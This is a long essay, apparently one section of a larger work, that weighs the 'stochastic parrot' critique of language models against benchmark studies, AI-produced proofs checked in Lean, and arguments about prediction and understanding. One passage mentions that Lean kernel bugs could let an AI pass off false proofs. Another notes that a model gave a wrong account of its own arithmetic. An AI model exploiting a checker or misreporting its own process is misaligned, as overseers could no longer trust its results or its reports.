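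In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argued that the search for a language model's weak points should start from the task it was trained for, predicting likely text. One of their tests asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that a shift of 13 turns "cat" into "png". Decoding is mechanical, so the likelihood of the hidden sentence shouldn't matter. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Still, a system that only guessed plausible sentences would almost never get an unlikely one exactly right, so GPT-4 must have done some actual decoding.

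The researchers repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning made o1 much better at the tests, especially at unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But o1 still did better on likely text. On the ciphers, it scored 92% for the most likely sentences and 47% for the least likely.

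The best-known test of this kind uses school arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 word problems from a popular benchmark into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Scores fell by up to about nine percentage points for some small models and by 0.3 points for GPT-4o. The researchers then added irrelevant details to problems, such as one in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is $44+58+88=190$, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such details lowered scores by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for an early version of o1.

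Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that most individual models' drops in accuracy on the templates were small enough to be chance, and that the new numbers could make the arithmetic harder. The kiwi result is harder to dismiss, but it too may not reflect a failure to reason. School problems seldom include irrelevant numbers, so a person might also assume the small kiwis matter and subtract them. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give the altered problems to people, so their study doesn't show how often people would do this.

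### Longer puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Apple researchers, again including Mirzadeh, changed the length of a problem instead of its wording. They used puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The rules stay the same as the stack grows, but the shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves.

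Models that write out their reasoning did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium length. Past a certain length, neither kind solved any. The reasoning models wrote less as the puzzles approached that length, though they had room to write more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the chatbot Claude Opus as a co-author, pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The Apple researchers had counted them as failures anyway. Lawsen also argued that long Hanoi solutions ran into the output limit, and reported that models could solve the puzzle with 15 disks if allowed to write a short program that prints the moves. He later said he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes. The unsolvable puzzles were a real flaw, but the output limit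 doesn't explain all the failures. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens, and the models had room for 64,000.

Occasional slips are a better explanation. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, it solves the whole puzzle with probability:

$$p^{\,2^n-1}$$

With $p=0.999$ for each move, the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake is 88% for seven disks, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. A system that knows the method but makes one mistake in a thousand moves would therefore be expected to collapse suddenly as disks are added, as would most people working by hand. Such mistakes don't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, or why some went wrong within the first few moves of a river-crossing puzzle.

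### Languages nobody speaks

Ciphers, word problems and disk puzzles all closely resemble material on the web. To get further from familiar text, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) invented languages for *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* and described them to models in plain English, without examples of correct output. They designed the tasks so that correct answers would look very unlike ordinary text, and a model that only continued common patterns would tend to answer incorrectly.

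Zimmerman and colleagues test what they call the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", which holds that regularities close to the surface, such as which symbols follow which and which tend to occur together, explain everything a language model does. They say people often take the phrase "stochastic parrot" to imply this, and they set aside what Bender and her coauthors originally meant by it. The hypothesis resembles the recombination claim but also covers simple patterns of grammar.

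They collected 50 answers per task from each of four models: GPT-4o, OLMo-2-32B, Llama-3-70B and Qwen3-32B. They tested Qwen3-32B both with and without written-out reasoning. All four are well behind the best models of late 2026. Llama had no post-training, so it is the closest to the kind of system the 2021 paper described.

Some of the tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw" and "jx". The models wrote an ordinary story, then an ordinary story after a prompt that listed the rare pairs, and finally a story in a new language built from those pairs. The table gives the median share of letter pairs that were rare, after the researchers had removed comments and other extra text:

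| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, rare pairs in the prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |

If models just repeated what was in the prompt, the last two columns would be similar. Llama used hardly any rare pairs in the new language, and its result there was not reliably different from its result for an ordinary story with the pairs in the prompt. The test counts letter pairs, so it doesn't measure whether the text in the new language told a story.

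In another group of tasks, models had to add an irrelevant second verb to every verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". In a stricter version, the second verb had to be unrelated in meaning to the first. All five models then chose less similar verbs, although they marked fewer of them correctly. The instruction doesn't specify which verb to use, so a model needs some measure of how close two meanings are. It also has to use that measure to counter its usual tendency to choose words that go together.

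The translation tasks are the hardest and provide the best evidence. In one of them, the model had to translate between two invented systems with about 15 rules, including these verb endings:

| Tense | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Past | -qw | -jx |
| Present | -jx | -kz |
| Future | -kz | -qw |

Copying an ending across always produces the wrong tense. A second translation task had about 17 rules. The correct answers were mostly digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen with reasoning had a median similarity to the answer key of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama both scored 0.

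Qwen with reasoning also matched an answer key exactly a few times, which is very unlikely to have happened through luck or memorization. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated text. The exact matches are good evidence against the strong hypothesis for this model.

They conclude that the hypothesis fails "even for base-model LLMs", meaning models without post-training. The evidence for base models is much weaker. On the easier translation task, Llama's answers were closer to the key than random strings were, but a model could do that by using roughly the right letters in roughly the right form. The clearest successes came from a model with extensive post-training, including training for reasoning.

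Qwen's answers depended on what the instructions meant, so the phrase "without any reference to meaning" is hard to defend here, unless meaning is defined, as Bender and Koller define it, to require recovering or having an intent. The tests were not designed to show whether a model has intents, and Zimmerman and colleagues do not claim that any of the models understands as a person does.

### Games without instructions

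ARC-AGI-3 tests much newer models on unfamiliar tasks. It is a set of small computer games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%.

Results depend partly on the setup, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November scores in two posts, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*:

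| Date | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best models at the time | ARC Prize's launch test | under 1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | standard | 79% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | standard | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

Changing the setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost 30 points, so the perfect score depended on the adapted software as well as the model. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games after March. Still, knowing only which words go together would be little help in a game with unexplained rules. Playing well requires forming some idea of how the game works, so the scores are indirect evidence for a world model, though they don't show what that model looks like inside the network.

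### Proofs that were in no corpus

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced the news on his blog under an ironic headline. Many readers missed the irony and scolded him for calling the systems parrots on the day they proved the most famous conjecture in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the conjecture in terms that happen to suit the headline. Prime numbers are distributed almost as if each whole number $t$ were prime at random, with probability $1/\ln t$. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, the hypothesis is equivalent to this limit on the error, for some constant $C$:

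$$\left|\pi(x)-\int_2^x\frac{dt}{\ln t}\right|\le C\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$$

For example, the random rule predicts about 78,627 primes up to one million, and there are 78,498. Computers had checked the pattern up to very large numbers, but nobody had proved that it always holds.

AI systems also produced two earlier results that autumn. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can lead to infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles in which every rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture holds that, unless every problem in the class NP has an efficient solution,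 no efficient method can reliably distinguish puzzles where almost all the rules can be satisfied from those where almost none can.

A corpus can't contain a proof that nobody has written, so these results rule out the strongest version of the recombination claim, that a model's output consists of long passages from its training text. A proof of an open problem also needs a new structure, even if every line looks familiar, and searches for copied phrases can't provide evidence of that structure. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction.

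A new proof may still be built from existing methods. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes how Alpöge set out to adapt a method by Sergei Stepanov that mathematicians already used for a related problem about function fields. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. One can call this recombination, but the same is true of most proofs by people.

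Models don't necessarily recite well-known proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models re-proved all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, citing only what Euclid's system made available at that point. The web has many copies of Euclid's proofs, yet the models' proofs were almost twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs in the earlier results they cited.

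### How much did people contribute?

A person may also have supplied the decisive idea. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that current AI could not have reached it alone, since Alpöge guided Claude for months. Credit for the Navier–Stokes proof is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the system may have started from a human plan, though it still didn't copy a proof from the web.

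Other results depended less on guidance. Torres cites a count of 377 results in OpenAI's October release, most of them from a single prompt. (Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts.) Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, describes a test in June in which four systems worked on ten research problems without human help. Independent experts who didn't know where the solutions came from accepted at least one solution for seven of the problems.

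Famous successes don't show how often such systems fail. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) ran a system of several cooperating AI agents on about 3,800 open problems taken from research papers, with no guidance on individual problems. It solved about 200, or roughly 5%, which is a low rate but a remarkable one for questions that specialists had left unanswered.

### What a computer check establishes

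The proofs of all three famous results come with versions that a computer can check. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge released only this version and a four-page note. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* gives the size of the proof as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The files are written in Lean, a language in which every step of a proof is explicit enough for a small program, the kernel, to accept or reject it regardless of how persuasively it is worded.

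A check can still go wrong in other places, for instance if the formal statement isn't quite the theorem people care about. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any such proof only eight days before the release:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement and not some other?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

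On November 21, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified that the proof met all four criteria. They compared the statements using two independent tools and checked the proof with Lean's own kernel and several separately written checkers.

Past bugs in Lean's kernel have allowed "proofs" that 0 equals 1, and Aaronson wants the remaining weaknesses fixed before an AI exploits them. He also points out that people have retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but none that had one. A chatbot's fluent argument is therefore not good evidence by itself, and Bender and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2021.

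### Correct by chance?

Before the proofs of 2026, Bender expressed the view that when a language model's output is correct, it is correct by chance. In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she compared using such a model to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions.

If she meant that true answers are a matter of luck, the proofs refute her. A Magic 8 Ball can be right about whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it can't prove it. Suppose a proof depended on just 100 choices, with an even chance of getting each one right. A complete guess would succeed once in

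$$2^{100}\approx1.3\times10^{30}$$

attempts. If each of the 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents had made one full attempt per second for 88 hours, they would have made about three billion. To expect even one success, they would have had to get each choice right about 80% of the time. Real proofs involve many more choices than that.

In these systems, it is mostly the language model that proposes steps leading toward the theorem, with whatever direction people give it. A defender of the critique could credit the checker instead, because it throws out the failures. The checker does help a great deal by catching invalid steps early, but there are endless valid steps that lead nowhere. The kernel accepts those as readily as useful ones, so something else has to propose the useful ones.

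The milder reading, that nothing in the system aims at truth, reasonably describes a model that has only learned to predict text. It is hard to defend for a model whose post-training rewarded checked answers, and harder still for one that revises whatever a proof checker rejects. In ordinary use, however, there is usually no checker, and a reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether an answer is right.

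In September, Gebru and Bender (2026) also argued that experts who examined that summer's mathematical results found them less novel than they had appeared (*「超知能」近づく？*, the Japanese edition of an essay for MIT Technology Review). This objection bears directly on the recombination claim, and it may be right about particular results. But they published it before the Unique Games and Riemann proofs, and Moshkovitz's opinion of the Unique Games proof counts against it.

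### Proof without insight

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede accept that a formal proof can be checked mechanically, but argue that this is not enough. They think people should be able to share and understand a proof, and that it should give them insight into why the theorem is true. Such a proof gives readers a special sort of reason to believe the theorem, because they can go through it themselves without having to trust anyone, which nobody can do with 17 million lines of code.

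Mathematicians have no readable version of the proof. The written proof is about 60,000 pages long, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Alpöge first wrote that it was more than 250,000 pages, then said that number was a joke. Aaronson expects that people will need years to reconstruct the ideas.

The mathematician Najib Idrissi takes a middle position in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). He argues that knowing a statement is true is valuable, sometimes enormously so, even if the proof explains nothing to him, but he would not regard the work as finished. When he uses language models, he finds that their mathematical writing is often reasonable from one paragraph to the next while the text as a whole lacks direction, and he has seen little sign that they can build a theory.

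De Toffoli and Duede's objection concerns how well readers can understand the proof. It doesn't support the recombination claim, since a proof can be both new and unreadable. Nor does it show that the system lacks a world model or didn't understand the argument, because people can fail to follow a proof that its author understands.

But a correct proof doesn't show that whatever produced it understands anything. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer program to check well over a thousand cases. The program's results were correct, but nobody thought it understood maps. The comparison is not exact, because Claude did far more than check cases that people had set up for it. Asking Claude what it was thinking wouldn't settle the matter either, since Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong account of how it added two numbers.

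## Does predicting text well require understanding it?

Nobody has a full account of how a large language model produces text, so defenders of scaling often argue from its training. Training pushes a model to predict text, and much text is hard to predict without understanding what it is about. If this argument is right, models that predict better also understand better, and the phrase "without any reference to meaning", which "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses to describe language models, applies only to weak ones.

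### What training minimises

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "The Earth revolves around the ...". A good model gives "sun" a high probability here. Its "surprise" at the token that actually comes next is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) asks only for a good estimate of these probabilities, and the logarithm turns the estimate into a score. These are the scores of a model that gave "sun" 90% and of one that gave it 10%:

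$$-\ln 0.9\approx 0.11$$

$$-\ln 0.1\approx 2.30$$

Pretraining lowers the average surprise over all $n$ tokens of the corpus, a quantity that researchers call the loss:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

The loss falls very regularly as developers scale up. According to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), it depends in an almost law-like way on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computation spent on training. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of data, a common form of this "scaling law" is:

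$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Researchers find the constants by training many models of different sizes. $E$ is the floor of about 1.61 used earlier to estimate how much a model can store. At this floor, even a perfect predictor would on average be as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. A tenfold increase in both parameters and data roughly halves the distance to the floor, so a model with a loss of 2.01 would improve to 1.81, and then to 1.71 after another tenfold increase. Each step takes about a hundred times as much computation as the one before. The law predicts the average loss very well, but not which tokens the model will get better at predicting.

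### The detective story

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, made the best-known version of the argument in March 2023, the day after GPT-4's release, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes text as "a projection of the world". A network that predicts text well can be used to compress it, because a program can give short codes to the tokens the network predicts as likely. Sutskever argued that to compress the data really well, "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist ...".

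His example is a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and names the criminal. Predicting that name requires following the clues, so a system that gets better at such predictions understands more of the story.

Sutskever also had some evidence. Years earlier, OpenAI had trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons came to track whether the review was positive or negative, without being trained to do so. A reviewer's opinion affects which words come next, so tracking it helps with prediction.

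Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) that "you have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately". He gave GPT-4 a riddle about a house whose rooms are white, blue or yellow. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4 advised repainting only the blue rooms, because painting the yellow ones would waste resources. The answer is good, but a single riddle can't show how GPT-4 arrived at it.

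*AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) uses a geometry textbook as its example instead of the detective. Someone who sees one sentence of a proof can guess that the missing symbol stands for a point, but a reader who knows some geometry and has the previous page can be almost certain which point.

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. *Scaling.* Larger models trained on more text get close to the lowest possible average error.
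2. *Hard cases.* A model can get that close only if it also predicts tokens like the culprit's name.
3. *Working out.* It can predict those tokens only by working out the answer from the text.
4. *Understanding.* Working out the answer from the text is understanding the text.

So a large enough model, trained on enough text, understands what it reads.

### How much is the culprit's name worth?

A detective novel can run to 100,000 tokens. Suppose there are six suspects and a model gives each the same probability of being the murderer. Its loss on the murderer's name is $\ln 6\approx1.79$, which adds only 0.000018 to its average loss per token over the novel. Suppose another model can't identify the murderer either, but raises the probability it gives to 1,000 easy tokens from 98% to 99%. This lowers its total loss by about 10, more than five times as much as identifying the murderer would.

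Most text contains many words that can be predicted without reasoning. *BOW* (2025) trains models to reason about the next word, but first has to pick out the words that require it. In a story about a mother's gift of socks and a swimsuit, predicting the word after "This winter, to stay warm, I put on a pair of" takes some thought about cold weather, while grammar is enough to predict "of" after "my mom gave me a pair".

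A low average loss therefore guarantees very little about the hard cases. If a model's loss is 0.1 above the floor, that excess would have to fall below 0.000018 to be too small to include the error of missing the culprit, even in a corpus made up entirely of detective novels. If the excess halves with each tenfold increase in parameters and data, that would take thirteen more such increases, which nobody will ever carry out.

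In practice, a model might solve the murder much sooner. Keeping track of who knows what, who is lying and who wants the money helps predict thousands of tokens before the last page, and millions in other books. A network that learns to do this for those tokens could then use the same skill to predict the culprit's name. This makes the second premise reasonable to expect, but it doesn't follow from the average.

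A theorem in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) supports that expectation for recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. If training minimises the loss over such networks, no test below a certain complexity can distinguish the next $k$ tokens of a real document from $k$ tokens that the model writes in their place. The required network size grows only moderately with $k$. So if a simple program could detect that the detectives in the model's stories keep accusing the wrong people, the model would not yet have reached the minimum. But recognising a wrong solution may take a very complicated program, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training reaches the minimum.

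### Getting the name without solving the case

A model can also predict the culprit's name because the book was in its training data. Gupta (2025), in *WhoDunIt*, turned Sutskever's example into a test using out-of-copyright mysteries by writers such as Agatha Christie and Arthur Conan Doyle. GPT-4-turbo named the culprit in 83.5% of trials, GPT-4o in 82.7% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in 74.1%. Gupta thinks the models were probably trained on the stories and on commentary about them. Accuracy dropped noticeably when he swapped the characters' names, but rose again when the new names came from *Harry Potter* or belonged to film stars. Familiar names therefore seem to help even when they belong to the wrong story.

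The task was also easier than predicting the last page. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) notes that the models read the full text, which would normally include the detective's solution. It also notes that most tests of this kind score the culprit's name and not the evidence for it, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a reasoned answer.

Short mystery puzzles are closer to Sutskever's example when the model doesn't see the solution. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 solved fewer than 40% of such puzzles, far below human performance. According to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), the puzzles came from a website, so GPT-4 may even have trained on some of them. Sutskever had said that GPT-4 understood more than its predecessor because it predicted the next word better. Even if he was right, GPT-4 was still poor at solving these mysteries. GPT-4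 is now very old, and its score is no guide to how well models that prove open conjectures would do. But the score does show that a model can write fluently about almost anything before it can do what Sutskever argued good prediction requires.

A model can also fail to predict a sentence for reasons other than misunderstanding. Underwood (2024), in *Can language models predict the next twist in a story*, points out that a model may fail on Jane Austen's next sentence because it is bad at Regency prose, even if it has followed the plot. Average surprise depends on both style and plot, so it can drop because a model has learned to imitate Austen's sentences. To remove style from the comparison, Underwood has the model read about 900 words of a novel and predict what will happen next, then compares the prediction with the model's own summary of the next passage.

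### The predictor that training finds

Even if the best possible predictor understands everything, training might produce a different one, like the network that predicted planetary orbits without Newton's law.

The same uncertainty counts against Sutskever's opponents. *Against LLM reductionism* points out that training a model to predict tokens doesn't tell us how it does so. It could use a table of phrases or a detailed picture of the world. Bender and Koller's octopus argument and Sutskever's detective argument are both attempts to settle in advance what training can produce, the first from what the data lacks and the second from what the goal demands. But training produced a world model in Othello-GPT and failed to produce one in the orbit network, so it neither rules out world models nor guarantees them.

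In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the field was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. That is consistent with his claim that better prediction brings more understanding, but it suggests that he no longer expects scale alone to make models generalise as well as people.

In an earlier interview with Patel, he rejected the idea that a system trained to predict human writing can never outperform humans. The detective story helps to explain why. Its author chose the culprit first and could then plant the clues, but a reader has to work out the culprit from those clues. Predicting a text can therefore take more skill than writing it.

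### Compression and understanding

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, examine the last premise with an example from the history of astronomy. Kepler learned about the planets by reducing two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have compressed Brahe's records, by rewriting them in shorthand, without learning anything about the planets.

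They describe understanding a subject as having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. With such a model, a person can predict things that would otherwise have to be stored separately. Compression is therefore a by-product of understanding, which they call a "shadow", but it can also have other causes, as shorthand shows. They argue that people care about understanding because it is a sign of competence that will survive new conditions. We would rather fly with a pilot who understands the aircraft than with one who has only managed routine flights. If a system solves a mystery but fails when the names are changed, that is evidence against understanding.

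This account also explains how a system could understand something but be unable to teach it. People prefer short, clear principles partly because they have to show others that they are competent and pass on their skills in conversation. A network trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to do either, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for people to follow.

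If they are right about what understanding is, the fourth premise is plausible for a system that reliably works out culprits, including in unfamiliar stories and when the names are changed. Bender and Koller instead define understanding as recovering what a speaker intends. Prediction is relevant to that, because the best guess about a character's next words often depends on what the character wants. But a system can infer characters' motives without having any of its own. The detective argument can therefore at most support the claim that a system understands other people's intents, and Bender now requires more than that for taking part in communication.

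The argument therefore gives a good reason to expect prediction to produce some understanding, but it does not prove that any particular model has it. Proving that requires tests and interventions on actual networks.

### People as predictors

Altman was joking when he called himself and his readers stochastic parrots, but Hinton has made a similar point seriously. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he described a writer in mid-sentence who thinks of a word because it fits, but can't say exactly why. He said this could be called autocomplete, yet it draws on more or less everything the writer has ever learned.

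In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that dismissing language models as next-token predictors confuses two levels of description. At the level where a language model predicts tokens, a person's brain predicts what the senses will report next. But "predictor" isn't a useful description of people at the level where they think about algebra or lunch, and Alexander thinks the same is true of AI.

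Bender answered the comparison on WHYY radio, saying that people do pick up and reuse others' phrases, "because they're meaningful to us" and to communicate something.

Her answer rebuts the claim that people have no communicative intent, since someone who shouts "Fire!" wants others to get out. It doesn't rebut Alexander's version, because he doesn't deny that people mean what they say. He uses them as an example of something that predicts at one level and understands at another. If a brain can do both, calling a machine a predictor doesn't rule out that it understands. It doesn't show that the machine understands either, since many predictors, including the table of cats and mice, understand nothing.

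Bender also made a small concession in the WHYY interview, saying that a language model has access to "a shadow" of conventional meaning because words with similar meanings turn up in similar contexts. This is a weaker claim than "without any reference to meaning". Piantadosi and Hill think most of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, so her disagreement with them is partly about how much of that meaning a model can pick up from context.

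### What post-training changes

Kelsey Piper objects that "next-token predictor" describes a stage of training that the public hardly ever sees. For her column in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), she tested GPT-2, which has had no post-training. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", it continued with an invented story about a president resigning under fire. When she added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, it treated the request as part of the text and continued with a story about a Mrs. Taylor. Current chatbots answer the question. Piper concludes that almost all their intelligent behaviour comes from post-training.

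GPT-2 lacks post-training, but it is also tiny and dates from 2019, as Piper partly acknowledges, so her comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. A fair test would compare one large model before and after post-training. GPT-3, when trained only to predict text, could already do sums and answer questions if given a suitable prompt.

A commenter on Piper's column disagreed with her, arguing that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage. The commenter said that post-training only shifts the probabilities and that nearly all the information is already in the pretrained model. Sutskever, a leading defender of scaling, expressed a similar view in 2023, when he said the second stage of training communicates to the network "what it is that we want it to be" without teaching it new knowledge.

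Both sides have part of the answer. The model still draws one token at a time, but the purpose of the probabilities changes. Pretraining adjusts them to match existing text, while much of post-training adjusts them to earn a high score. If $x$ is a request, $y$ an answer and $r(x,y)$ the score that a rater or a checking program gives it, training now tries to raise the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

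The model is no longer predicting a text, so "prediction" is a poor description of its output, much as it would be of a chess player's move.

Pretraining still affects how models perform, as o1's trouble with unlikely sentences showed. But Sutskever's remark about new knowledge is harder to defend now than in 2023. A model that attempts thousands of problems and keeps the solutions a checker accepts can find methods that aren't described anywhere in its corpus.

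### Bender against Bubeck

On March 25, 2025, Bender publicly debated the question with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who was lead author on a 2023 Microsoft paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) reports that the moderator, Eliza Strickland of IEEE Spectrum, asked whether language models really understand or just mimic their training data.

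Bender said that language models do not understand text, and that a chatbot's output makes sense only because its readers give it meaning. She argued that the claim that they understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, which nobody can check while companies hide the training data. In her view, text that looks like reasoning shows only how closely a system models that data.

Bubeck answered that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder". He didn't think benchmarks could show it either, and recommended probing a system in conversation to find out how deep its understanding goes. He said people should perhaps ask whether a chatbot has helped *them* understand something. He expected mathematicians not to accept a breakthrough by a language model until people could fully grasp it. By the end of the debate, he was calling the systems both parrot and spark, on a shifting continuum.

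Bubeck's position is weaker than Sutskever's, because a low prediction error can't imply anything that depends on the beholder. Bender's demand for open data is reasonable, and researchers can now compare the output of OLMo and similar models with the full training corpus. But she also treated good answers as a measure of how well a system models its data, and on that view a better answer could never be evidence of understanding. Bubeck's forecast about mathematics was only half right. Lean's maintainers certified the Riemann proof before anyone could follow it, but many mathematicians won't consider the work finished until they can follow it themselves.

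Neither Bender nor Bubeck likes the term "artificial intelligence", and both were uneasy about people treating chatbots as human. But Bender urged schools, hospitals and courts to refuse synthetic text, while Bubeck advised people to try the tools and judge their value for themselves.

### A metaphor at its limits

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, think Bender and her coauthors were right about early language models but that the parrot metaphor should now be dropped. Reasoning models test their own intermediate steps, detect mistakes and try again. Unlike parrots, they gain information from their own output. Kempt and Lavie call this "simulated reasoning" and count it as a real form of reasoning, much as a simulated calculation still gives the sum.

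They don't think the models reason the way humans do. In their view, the models lack grounding and common sense, so their reasoning is brittle, and a problem that only looks like a familiar one can mislead them. But they want people to ask whether a system reasons at a human level, rather than assume that reasoning unlike a human's must be worse.

They also argue that someone who thinks of a chatbot as a parrot may underestimate it, become more vulnerable to its misuse and see less need for regulation. Those risks are a reason to choose another metaphor even if this one is accurate.

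Their account of the differences is less well supported. They cite the common view that language models have no internal map of the world and so can't make strict deductions. Evidence from inside networks suggests that the first claim isn't true in general, and the computer-checked proofs that came later in 2026 are strict deductions, regardless of what produced them.

### Hypothesis, definition or warning?

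People still argue about the phrase "stochastic parrot" partly because they use it to make different claims. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026), a LessWrong post, counts seven, ranging from the claim that language models are simple chains of word probabilities to the claim that machines lack some non-physical ingredient of thought. The post argues that critics who lose on one claim can move to another without admitting it.

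It declares the first of these dead because transformers are not Markov chains, systems in which the next token depends only on a fixed number of preceding ones. Strictly speaking, a transformer with a limited context is one. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, a table of its probabilities would need this many rows:

$$50{,}000^{1000}\approx10^{4699}$$

No corpus has enough text to fill such a table by counting, so the network has to compute the probabilities in some other way. Calling the network a Markov chain doesn't explain how it does this.

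As a *hypothesis*, the phrase means that surface patterns explain everything a model writes, which is the claim Zimmerman and colleagues tested. The Texas swap and the translations between invented languages are evidence against it, at least for the models involved. A defender could strengthen the hypothesis again by showing that a simpler system with access only to the wording does equally well on the same tasks.

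Bender (2024) defines a language model in her slides as "a model of the distribution of the spellings of (parts of) words" in a collection of text. A definition can't be false, but a given system may not fit it. GPT-3 did, but a chatbot whose developers have trained it toward high scores no longer models the distribution of any collection. The definition also can't establish what a system is unable to do. Even if a system only models spellings, the claim that it can't track a plot is a hypothesis that needs evidence.

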